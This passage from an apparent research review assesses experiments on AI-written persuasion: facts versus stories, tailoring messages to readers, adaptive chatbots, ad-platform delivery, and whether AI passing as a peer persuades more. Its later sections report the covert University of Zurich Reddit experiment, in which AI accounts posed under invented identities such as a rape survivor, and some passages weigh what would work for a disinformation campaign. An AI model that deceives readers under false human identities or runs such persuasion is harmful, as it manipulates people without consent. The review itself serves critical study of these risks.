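More than a third of the effect remained a month later, but the researchers measured this for conversations with GPT-4o as a whole, without separating facts from stories. If stories last longer in memory, as Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann found, the ranking of the strategies could have changed by then.

### A repeat with newer models

The information instruction has not always had an advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction, word for word, to four models in August 2025. Their first experiment randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to conditions on one of two issues. The chatbot argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The outcome was the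 share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards.

On immigration, the information instruction raised that share by 19.6 percentage points and a plain instruction to persuade raised it by 21.0. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3, so neither instruction was clearly better. For Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, the information instruction did better by 0.7 to 1.8 points, differences that could be due to chance. For GPT-4.1 it did much worse, raising the share by 12.7 points compared with 17.1 for the plain instruction. After a second experiment with newer models, Chen and colleagues concluded that the information instruction helps Claude and Grok and substantially hurts GPT.

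One possible explanation is that newer models supply plenty of facts without being asked. The chatbots in the first experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, which leaves room for many claims under any instruction. If that's right, asking for more facts would change little and might make some models tedious. The study weakens the case for telling a model to use facts, but it didn't report a comparison with storytelling, so it doesn't support telling the model to use stories instead. It also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the *Levers* study, so quirks of those two could have affected the results a good deal.

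### Stories about the reader's own life

A story might be more persuasive if it were about the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write about how a policy would affect their own lives. A participant answers questions about their circumstances. The system turns the answers into an opening scene, forecasts how the policy would affect them, and plans a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

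The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about government funding for science. One group used the writing system to imagine waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. A comparison group read a story from earlier research about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the system for an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. Participants imagined an ordinary day on which card payments and navigation stopped working, while the comparison group read a scenario from a NATO workshop.

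In both experiments, the personal stories made the risk feel closer to people's own lives than the prepared story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 SD. The effect on attitudes varied more between topics. Attitude scores on science funding rose by 0.16 SD compared with reading the prepared story and by 0.10 SD compared with unrelated writing, though the second difference could be due to chance. Scores on satellites rose by 0.54 and 0.67 SD respectively, which is very large for this field.

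Both prepared texts were also stories, so these numbers don't show that stories persuade more than facts and can't be set against the *Levers* result. The experiments compared a story about oneself, which takes six or seven minutes to write, with a prepared story about somebody else. Nobody read a list of facts about science funding or satellites. The prepared stories were not very persuasive either. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that the story about the girl with cancer did no better than writing about a celebrity, and that the NATO scenario gained only about 0.13 SD.

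Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed between the two subjects because people had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other subject over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views about it. In the first experiment, too, the effect came from people who knew little about the subject. Their attitudes rose by 0.32 SD compared with the prepared story, while the effect was close to zero among the better informed.

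Most of the indirect effect on attitudes came through the feeling that the issue was close to one's own life. Transportation, or absorption in the story, contributed almost nothing by itself. As in the conversion studies, nobody randomly assigned these feelings, so this only suggests a mechanism.

Participants' comments describe weaknesses that any invented story could have. A precise detail can make a story more forceful but also give readers something to reject. The 14-month wait, for example, made the problem vivid for some people and unbelievable for others. Some became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Two people complained of personal but false suggestions, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

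The participants supplied much of the emotion themselves. They used more first-person pronouns and more words for worry and panic than the system did, while the system contributed places, objects and events. They accepted only 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study in which 266 people either debated with chatbots or read a fixed statement. Opinions barely moved overall, but either side's position was most likely to shift when the participant, not the chatbot, told a personal story, and often it was the chatbot that changed its position. People may be persuaded most easily by experiences they put into words themselves, which they can't do when they just read a post by a fake parent.

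### Stories that changed minds on Reddit

On the Reddit discussion forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the user's mind, they reply with the Greek letter delta. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) used these deltas to study persuasion outside the laboratory, in 963,253 comments written between 2013 and 2015, long before language models could have written them.

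Seven students read 620 posts and comments and marked which ones contained a story. The researchers trained software on these judgements and used it to score how story-like all the other comments were. Comments with higher scores earned more deltas, even after adjusting for length and for who was writing to whom. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of a delta by 1.57. Deltas are rare, so this would raise a comment's chance of earning one from about 1.1%, the average in the collection, to about 1.8%.

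Among the features of a story, curiosity, the sense that the writer has held back something the reader wants to know, was the strongest predictor of persuasion. Suspense helped a little, and surprise slightly reduced the odds of persuasion. Having clear characters and a sequence of events made little difference.

This evidence concerns real changes of opinion among unpaid readers, but the researchers did not assign the stories at random. People who take the trouble to write a good story may also have better arguments, and the researchers did not adjust for the quality of those arguments. Earlier studies of the same forum, including one by some of the same researchers, found a weak or negligible connection between stories and deltas. The forum's users have also asked to be persuaded, which people reading the comments under a news story rarely do.

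How well a personal story persuades also depends on the subject. In an example that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce, a user argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. Another replied that he used to put on an act on dates until enough people had given him that advice for it to sink in, and he won a delta. His story is close to a conversion message, but it is also good evidence, because one person helped by the advice is enough to refute the claim that it helps nobody. A reader needs the figures from the trial, not one half-empty bin, to judge whether most households will manage with fortnightly collections.

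### Emotional wording

A message can be emotional without telling a story. The bin message would still describe the same events without the line about feeling daft. To isolate the effect of emotional wording, an experiment has to vary how emotional a text is while keeping its content the same.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used GPT-4o to change how emotional arguments were while keeping their content the same. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument in less emotional language and the other in more emotional language. Readers rated the similarity in content between the rewrites and the originals at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Other readers compared the versions and chose the more convincing argument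 in each pair.

Changing how emotional an argument was did not change people's verdicts in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In the rest, more emotion sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Some of those changes must be noise, since a person who finds two arguments almost equally good may choose differently on another occasion. The difference between how often emotion helped and how often it hurt is therefore more informative than either figure alone. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online debating site, it helped and hurt about equally often, at roughly 18% each. In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics called for factual evidence.

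Readers in the experiment judged which argument was more convincing, but did not report whether either had changed their own opinion. The experiment also combined all emotions into one measure of intensity. A message that makes people angry may work differently from one that makes them proud, so the effects of different emotions could cancel out in the average.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on AI and concludes that instructions to write emotionally seem to produce less persuasive messages than instructions to reason logically. The paper's own experiment had a different purpose. It asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of an AI's prediction. People followed the AI more often when it explained itself in prose, whether it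 was right or wrong, and making the explanation more persuasive did not meaningfully change how accurate their decisions were. The explanations gave ordinary reasons, not personal stories, so the result is mainly a warning that fluent text can lead people to agree with an AI even when it is wrong.

### Why the results might differ

The *Levers* experiments may have underestimated how persuasive stories can be, because participants had read on a consent form that they might talk to an AI model. A reader can check a figure about the bins whoever supplies it, but a story about a neighbour's bin is evidence only if somebody saw the bin. Most explanations for why converts persuade also require the speaker to be a person. A peer-style message sent under a false human name could therefore recover some of the persuasiveness that a story loses when a chatbot tells it. How much it would recover is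 unknown, and it might be nothing, since the runner-up in those experiments was only 0.9 points behind.

Length may matter as well. In a nine-minute conversation, a model has room for 25 claims and can choose them to answer what the other person just said, while a comment under a news story has room for only a few. If each extra claim also added 0.30 points in a comment, which these experiments didn't test, four more claims would add only 1.2 points. Adding many figures would also make the comment sound more like a council leaflet than a message from a parent. But a story can also contain facts. The parent's message about the bins includes a claim about how full they were, and a campaign could easily add the official figures.

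People's attitudes to unfamiliar subjects are probably easier to change with any kind of message. The large effect of personal stories on attitudes to satellite security could therefore be mostly due to the subject's unfamiliarity. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which facts, too, persuaded voters more when they concerned candidates the voters knew less about. Researchers would have to test both stories and facts on the same obscure issue before claiming that stories have a special advantage on such issues.

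None of these experiments compared AI-written testimony with AI-written facts when both appeared under an ordinary person's name, which is the comparison that matters for a disinformation campaign. A simple experiment could do this. In the bins example, one group would read a comment containing only the parent's story, another would read a comment of the same length containing only figures from the trial, and a third would read the story with the figures included. A fourth group would read something irrelevant. All the comments would carry the same name, and participants would learn afterwards that a model had written them.

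Testing whether stories persuade more than facts is difficult because it takes so many people. Suppose the true difference is one point on a 0 to 100 scale, about the same as in the *Levers* study, and people's answers have an SD of 25 points. The difference, *d*, is then 0.04 SD, and the rule of thumb of 16/*d*² gives 10,000 people in each group. Asking for people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them would reduce this number. If the correlation between opinions before and after were 0.8, 3,600 people per group would be enough.

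The researchers should also ask people for their opinions again the next day. If the figures moved opinion by 6 points at first and the story by 5, and both effects faded at the rates Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann found, the effect a day later would be 1.6 points for the figures and 3.4 for the story.

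## Does tailoring a message to its reader make it more persuasive?

Experiments that compared tailored and generic political messages written by AI have mostly found that tailoring made them little or no more persuasive. Stronger results come mainly from studies that compared tailored messages with something other than generic ones, or that asked people how persuasive a message seemed without checking whether it changed their minds.

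### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose support for the new collection rounds averages 42 out of 100 among people who read something irrelevant, 46 among people who read a good generic message, and 47 among people who read a version written for them. The tailored message has a persuasive effect of 5 points, but the campaign could have had 4 of those without knowing anything about its readers. What it gets from tailoring is the remaining point:

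*gain from tailoring = effect of the tailored message − effect of the best generic message*

Many studies instead compare a matched message with a mismatched one, such as the version about smells sent to the parent of three. If support is 43 after the mismatched version, it is 4 points higher after the matched one. Most of that gap arises because the mismatched message does worse than the generic one, which a campaign can avoid by sending everyone the generic message.

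*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which personalised conversations with a chatbot led to larger charitable donations than unpersonalised conversations about an unrelated topic. The conversations differed in topic as well as personalisation, so the personal details, talking about charity, or both may have increased donations.

Results may also depend on what the sender knows about the reader.

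| Tailoring to | What the sender knows | How the bin message might change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, sex, education, job or party | The speaker becomes a retired man in a flat |
| Personality | Whether the reader is outgoing or reserved | "Half the street's doing it, and we swap tips at the gate." |
| Moral values | Whether the reader cares more about fairness or loyalty | "Why should people who waste less pay for people who waste more?" |
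| Stated reasons | The objection the reader has actually given | It answers the worry about smell because the reader mentioned it |
| Live reactions | How the reader responds during a conversation | It moves on from costs when the reader gets impatient |

Demographics are often only a way of guessing at the reader's reasons. Retired men who live in flats might typically worry that collecting food waste will smell, while one of them might worry about carrying the food caddy down three flights of stairs.

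### Finding a message persuasive and being persuaded

Perceived persuasion is a reader's own rating of how persuasive a message is. Actual persuasion is the change the message causes in what people think or do. Researchers like ratings because one person can rate ten messages in a few minutes. But someone who already supports the new bin rounds may rate the message about them highly without changing their mind, and a committed opponent may admire it and stay opposed.

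*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) defends its use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasion and people's attitudes or intentions. Squaring that figure gives 0.17, so ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes or intentions. The link is real but too weak for ratings to establish a gain of a point or two.

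### Ads matched to personality and values

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models could tailor messages to such traits in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first study, participants saw one iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and marked which they found more effective on a scale between the two. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extraverted ad. Results were similar for openness but not for agreeableness.

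The researchers also tested appeals for climate action tailored to different moral values. People who valued fairness, loyalty or authority tended to prefer the matching appeal, but people who valued care or purity did not. Across all the studies, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

These results show that a model can write recognisably different messages from a one-line description of the reader, and that people often prefer the one that suits them. They are little evidence of whether the messages change minds, since a person can prefer one of two ads without believing either. In one study, each participant saw only one version of the phone ad and one of the climate appeal. Matched versions still got higher ratings, but people who saw them weren't detectably more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

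Only the last study included a generic ad. ChatGPT wrote ads for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait, as measured by a questionnaire months earlier. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and could be due to chance. The generic ads were also a weak comparison, because they came from a one-sentence request and each participant saw one of five at random, whereas a real campaign would test several and use the best.

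Simchon and colleagues studied political ads in Britain and looked at only one personality trait, openness. Participants gave higher ratings to real Facebook ads that matched their own level of openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The effect of matching narrowly missed statistical significance for the GPT-3 ads. It was significant for the ChatGPT ads, but less than half as large as for the original ads.

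From a simulation, Simchon and colleagues estimate that a perfectly matched ad would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatched one. They count people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rises above the middle of a five-point scale. A shift of that size in votes would be enough to swing a close election, but the study did not measure opinions on the issues or include a generic ad for comparison. The same group later found that pop-up warnings did not get rid of the preference for matched ads (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025).

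Some traits may not be worth targeting. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 Americans one-line ads for an invented phone. People high in openness gave the phone 4.14 out of 5 after reading the AI-written ad for open people, and everyone else gave it 3.71. The AI-written ad for neurotic people did slightly worse with its intended readers than with others, though that difference could be due to chance. The study compared different people reading the same ad, so open people may have rated the phone higher simply because they like new phones more.

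### Tailored and generic political messages

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from a study of debates, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 900 participants debated a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. To measure actual persuasion, the study had participants rate their agreement with the proposition they debated from 1 to 5, before and after the debate.

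People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal details about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without such details. For example, if 40 in 100 people would end up above a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the odds are 40 to 60, and raising those odds by 81.2% would bring the number to about 55 in 100.

The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them, which was 48.7%. The 81.2% figure instead compares GPT-4 with personal details to a human without them. The researchers originally described the 48.7% difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The corrected P-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if tailoring did nothing,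 is 0.07 rather than 0.04, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the result is consistent with no gain or a very large one.

The debate format also makes the result harder to apply to people scrolling through comments, who haven't just spent ten minutes defending the opposite view. Participants had to argue for a side the researchers assigned them, and this tended to harden their opinions towards that side in every condition except tailored GPT-4. Those who debated the humans in the comparison therefore tended to move further from their opponent's view.

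In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested static messages in a much larger experiment, with 8,587 Americans. Some read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong facts, a generic message or nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to average support for its position, compared with reading nothing.

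| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four combined | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The generic message did significantly better than the tailored one on China and NATO, and the differences on the other two issues could be due to chance. With the issues combined (bottom row), tailored messages were 1.7 points ahead of wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points behind generic ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. Without the generic message as a comparison, the results would have pointed towards a benefit from tailoring instead of slightly against one.

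The combined figures also make a gain of several points very unlikely under these conditions, as the 95% interval calculated from the reported P-value of 0.226 is roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The strongest arguments may be the ones that appeal to nearly everybody. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what, say, religious women in their fifties believe. And even if it is accurate about the average, its messages may be written for a stereotype, which puts off the many members of the group who don't fit it. A better model or better data would reduce the last two problems, but not the first. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they agree with two critics that the experiment does not rule out effective personalisation by AI. They had tested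 one model with one style of instruction, and expected later experiments to find some advantage.

Later experiments have found small advantages at most. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal details added only 0.43 points in the *Levers* conversations. In an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, described in the next section, tailored AI comments changed posters' minds 18% of the time and generic ones 17%.

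Even with better information about the reader's politics, tailoring did not make messages detectably more persuasive in a German study. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, asked 271 people about political trade-offs, such as lower taxes against more social security. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a political profile and then wrote messages against their position on four issues. Average agreement afterwards was 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 9 with tailored messages and 3.22 with generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Tailored messages did slightly better on banning extremist parties and on government borrowing, and worse on nuclear power and motorway speed limits, but with so few participants this pattern may also be due to chance.

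An older study, cited by Behl and Zarbock, is more favourable to targeting. In 2023, Tappin and colleagues used machine learning to decide which message to send to whom, and found that targeting increased persuasion by 70% on a single issue. It worked only when they targeted by one characteristic, party affiliation, and Hackenburg and Margetts note that the advantage depended on the issue. Tappin's method used data on how different people respond to messages, whereas GPT-4 could draw only on generalisations about each group. A campaign that has already tested its messages on thousands of people might therefore gain more from targeting than one that only gives a model a list of facts about each reader.

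### Appeals for donations

Giving away money, even a tiny amount, is a stricter test of persuasion than expressing an opinion. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each represented by a short social media post. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. The posts were either generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone very different from the reader.

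In the first experiment, with 658 Americans, correctly tailored posts raised more money than wrongly tailored ones but no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, each tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain over the generic post was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent.

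Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the human-written posts in the second came from ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Their posts may have produced some of the new gain from tailoring, though the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of the AI's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94.

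Bad tailoring had a clearer effect on the ratings. The AI's wrongly tailored posts scored only 4.55, while wrongly tailored human posts were not rated significantly lower. A campaign that uses outdated or guessed data could therefore do worse by tailoring its messages than by sending everyone the same text.

### Reacting to a person's body

These profiles are fixed before the message is written, but a chatbot can also adapt during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of this with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants learned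 about this only halfway through the study.

Before participants learned of the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.33 points. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot's position than towards the ordinary one's on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07), and there was no clear evidence that this effect changed once they knew about the sensing. One participant said that the chatbot "didn't change my mind" but that its points were "quite valid".

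These effects are large, but the measurements may not have caused them. The ordinary chatbot lacked both the measurements and the instructions to adapt. The adaptive one also asked fewer questions, so it may have persuaded people by being more direct. A further test could give the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate. If that worked equally well, the reader's own heart rate would not explain the effect. The method also needs a sensor on the reader's body, which isn't available to someone posting a forum comment.

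### What an advertising platform does with a tailored message

Researchers decide who reads each message in an experiment, but Meta decides who sees an ad on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns. Its choice depends on how much the advertiser will pay, the ad's quality, and how likely each user is to interact with the ad. Meta's system predicts interaction partly from the ad's text, so changing the wording can change who sees it.

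El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested whether tailoring improved AI-written ads for a travel article in *The Guardian*. They first ran separate tests among British women, men, 18- to 24-year-olds and people aged 55 or over. They compared a generic ad with three tailored versions. One changed the tone, one introduced themes thought to interest the group, and one emphasised suitable parts of the article. None significantly increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the ad. Changing the tone reduced interaction among people aged 55 or over, from 19% with the generic ad to 14%.

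The researchers also showed the ads to 800 people in surveys. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing, but it had no significant advantage on Meta's platforms. Older people thought their peers would like the version with the changed tone best, although that version had reduced interaction in their age group.

El Fraihi and colleagues then ran the ads without telling Meta whom to target. The audience for an ad with only a picture was 62.7% male. Adding text in a tone meant for women cut this to 54.4%. Emphasising the parts of the article likely to appeal to young adults raised their share of the audience from 40.9% to 49.1%. But two of the three versions meant for older people cut the share of people aged 55 or over from 14.1% to about 8%.

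A tailored ad can therefore look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 20% of parents and 10% of other people interact with any ad about bins, whatever it says. If Meta shows the generic ad to an audience that is 40% parents, 14% of viewers will interact with it. If the tailored ad's wording raises the share of parents to 60%, the figure rises to 16%, although the new wording hasn't made anyone more likely to respond. Meta's tool for comparing ads doesn't prevent this, because it splits the audience into separate groups but still lets the system choose who sees the ad within each group. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore do not treat their results on interaction as estimates of how persuasive the messages were.

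For a campaign, the change in who sees an ad may be the more useful effect. Tailored wording can steer an ad towards young people or women without any explicit targeting. Meta's system also tended to deliver tailored ads at a lower cost per interaction. But a campaign aimed at pensioners might pay for an ad that hardly any of them see.

### Why the findings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how strong the generic message is. A single message about bins could say, "I was worried about the space and the smell", and then answer both worries. It would be one sentence longer than either tailored version and would suit both readers. The better a model becomes at writing messages like that, the less tailoring can add, whereas a one-line holiday ad is much easier to improve on.

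Readers' ratings of how persuasive a message is probably also overstate the effect of tailoring, because a message can seem apt without being more convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts asked readers what kind of person would find the message they had read persuasive. Those who had read a tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They had noticed the fit slightly, but it had not made them agree with the message more.

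Small samples give noisy estimates. By the rule of thumb used earlier, and assuming the same spread of answers, an experiment would need about 54,000 people in each group to detect a gain of about 0.017 SD, the size found in the *Levers* study. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people debate each version of GPT-4, enough to detect a difference of about 0.33 SD. A study of that size will usually miss a small true gain, and when the gain is statistically significant, the estimate will be far too large.

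The format may also matter, since a model that knows the reader's background has more chances to use it in a ten-minute debate than in a 200-word message, although personal details hardly helped in the *Levers* conversations, which were about as long as such a debate. One reason may be that any conversation already involves the most useful kind of tailoring. Once someone has said that they're worried about the smell, a chatbot can answer that worry without knowing their age or party. The "generic" chatbots in these experiments could all do this, which makes the measured gain from personal details smaller. This kind of tailoring may also help explain why conversations persuade more than static messages.

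A campaign can also use stated reasons in a static message, by replying to an objection that someone has posted in public. Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailoring to facts about who people were, and Behl and Zarbock tested tailoring to their general political priorities. Neither experiment gave the model the reader's own reason for disagreeing, as the two versions of the bin message do. Researchers could test whether answering that reason is more persuasive by asking opponents of the new rounds for their main objection, then randomly assigning them to read an answer to that objection, an answer to someone else's, or a generic message that answers the two most common ones.

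## Can an AI pass as a peer, and does the pretence help it persuade?

A language model can pass as a peer in a short message, because readers can rarely tell AI-written text from human writing. It is much less clear whether passing as a peer makes the model more persuasive. In the best-known field experiment, AI accounts with invented lives changed minds far more often than ordinary users did, but the researchers didn't test whether the invented lives were the reason. Telling readers that a message came from an AI has mostly made little difference to how much it changed their opinions, though the messages in those experiments relied on evidence rather than personal experience.

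### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a delta to a comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* summarises the results. The researchers randomly assigned new posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

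For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a model chose the best. One of the accounts then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content. The summary covers comments on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 of those posts because the rest had since disappeared from the forum.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
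|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised comments did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters, but their lead over the generic comments could easily be due to chance. Comments from a model trained to sound like a member of the forum did only about half as well as either, which counts against the idea that AI comments persuade by sounding like a peer. However, the personalised and generic comments came from a mixture of three models, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap.

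The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so comparisons among those conditions are fair. The comparison with humans is less fair, because the human figure is an average of all the direct replies users wrote, including hasty ones, while every AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The AI comments also arrived early, although the researchers report that adjusting for timing did not change the result.

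The missing posts, 55% of the total, are a bigger problem. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, those who remained were unusually easy to persuade. In the worst case, none of the missing posts would have produced a delta. If they were spread evenly across the conditions, the personalised rate would then fall from 18% to about 8%. That is still three times the human rate, though deletions may have inflated the human rate too. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts eventually earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, an overall rate of 7.7%. This is presumably lower because it includes posts that later disappeared.

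A delta is also a modest achievement, because the poster has asked to be challenged and can award one for only a partial change of view. In one exchange that the researchers reproduce, the poster gives a delta as thanks for a comment pointing out factors the poster had ignored. Nobody asked the posters a week later whether the change in their views had lasted.

### What the invented identities added

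One of the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third as a former surrogate mother in an argument about banning paid surrogacy.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. A language model labelled their contents, and the researchers checked samples of its work. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, in 42.9% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. It referred to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8%. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, and that people who made one relied more on experience than on sources. The AI comments therefore contained both more testimony and more citations than human ones,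 and either could explain their success.

False identities appeared in 42.9% of the comments. If each condition supplied about a third of the comments, these identities can't all have belonged to the personalised condition, though The Decoder suggests they did. The generic comments probably included invented lives as well, so the small gap between generic and personalised comments does not measure the effect of a false identity. To measure that, the researchers would have had to post the same argument with or without the identity, chosen at random. The released comments do not show which condition each came from, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not examine whether those with an invented identity received more deltas.

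### The dispute over consent

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers did not ask for permission and told the moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April in a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected that the researchers had profiled and manipulated people who had never agreed to take part. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

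The researchers replied that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to other people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented.

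The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. After the complaint, the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication. The university also said that the researchers were responsible, not the university, because the lead researcher had left before the study began.

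Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Only a short summary of their results is therefore available, and outsiders would need the full analysis to check the delta rates.

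### Writing like a party supporter

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 4,955 Americans in late 2023 for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025). About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Except for a control group, which read nothing, participants read short messages for or against one of three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages in its ordinary voice and others in the language of a committed Democrat or Republican. Professional political consultants wrote a third set.

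On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 was 1.2 points more persuasive writing as a supporter of the reader's own party than in its ordinary voice when it argued for the statements, and 1.3 points less persuasive when it argued against them. Both differences could be due to chance.

The matching voice had an advantage over the other party's voice of 3.7 points in messages against vaccine mandates and 4.3 points in messages claiming that elections are rigged. As with tailoring, though, a campaign has no reason to send the mismatched version. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary voice, the advantage disappeared on vaccine mandates and shrank to 2.6 points on rigged elections, which is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The rigged-elections result deserves a larger test because the claim is a natural subject for disinformation.

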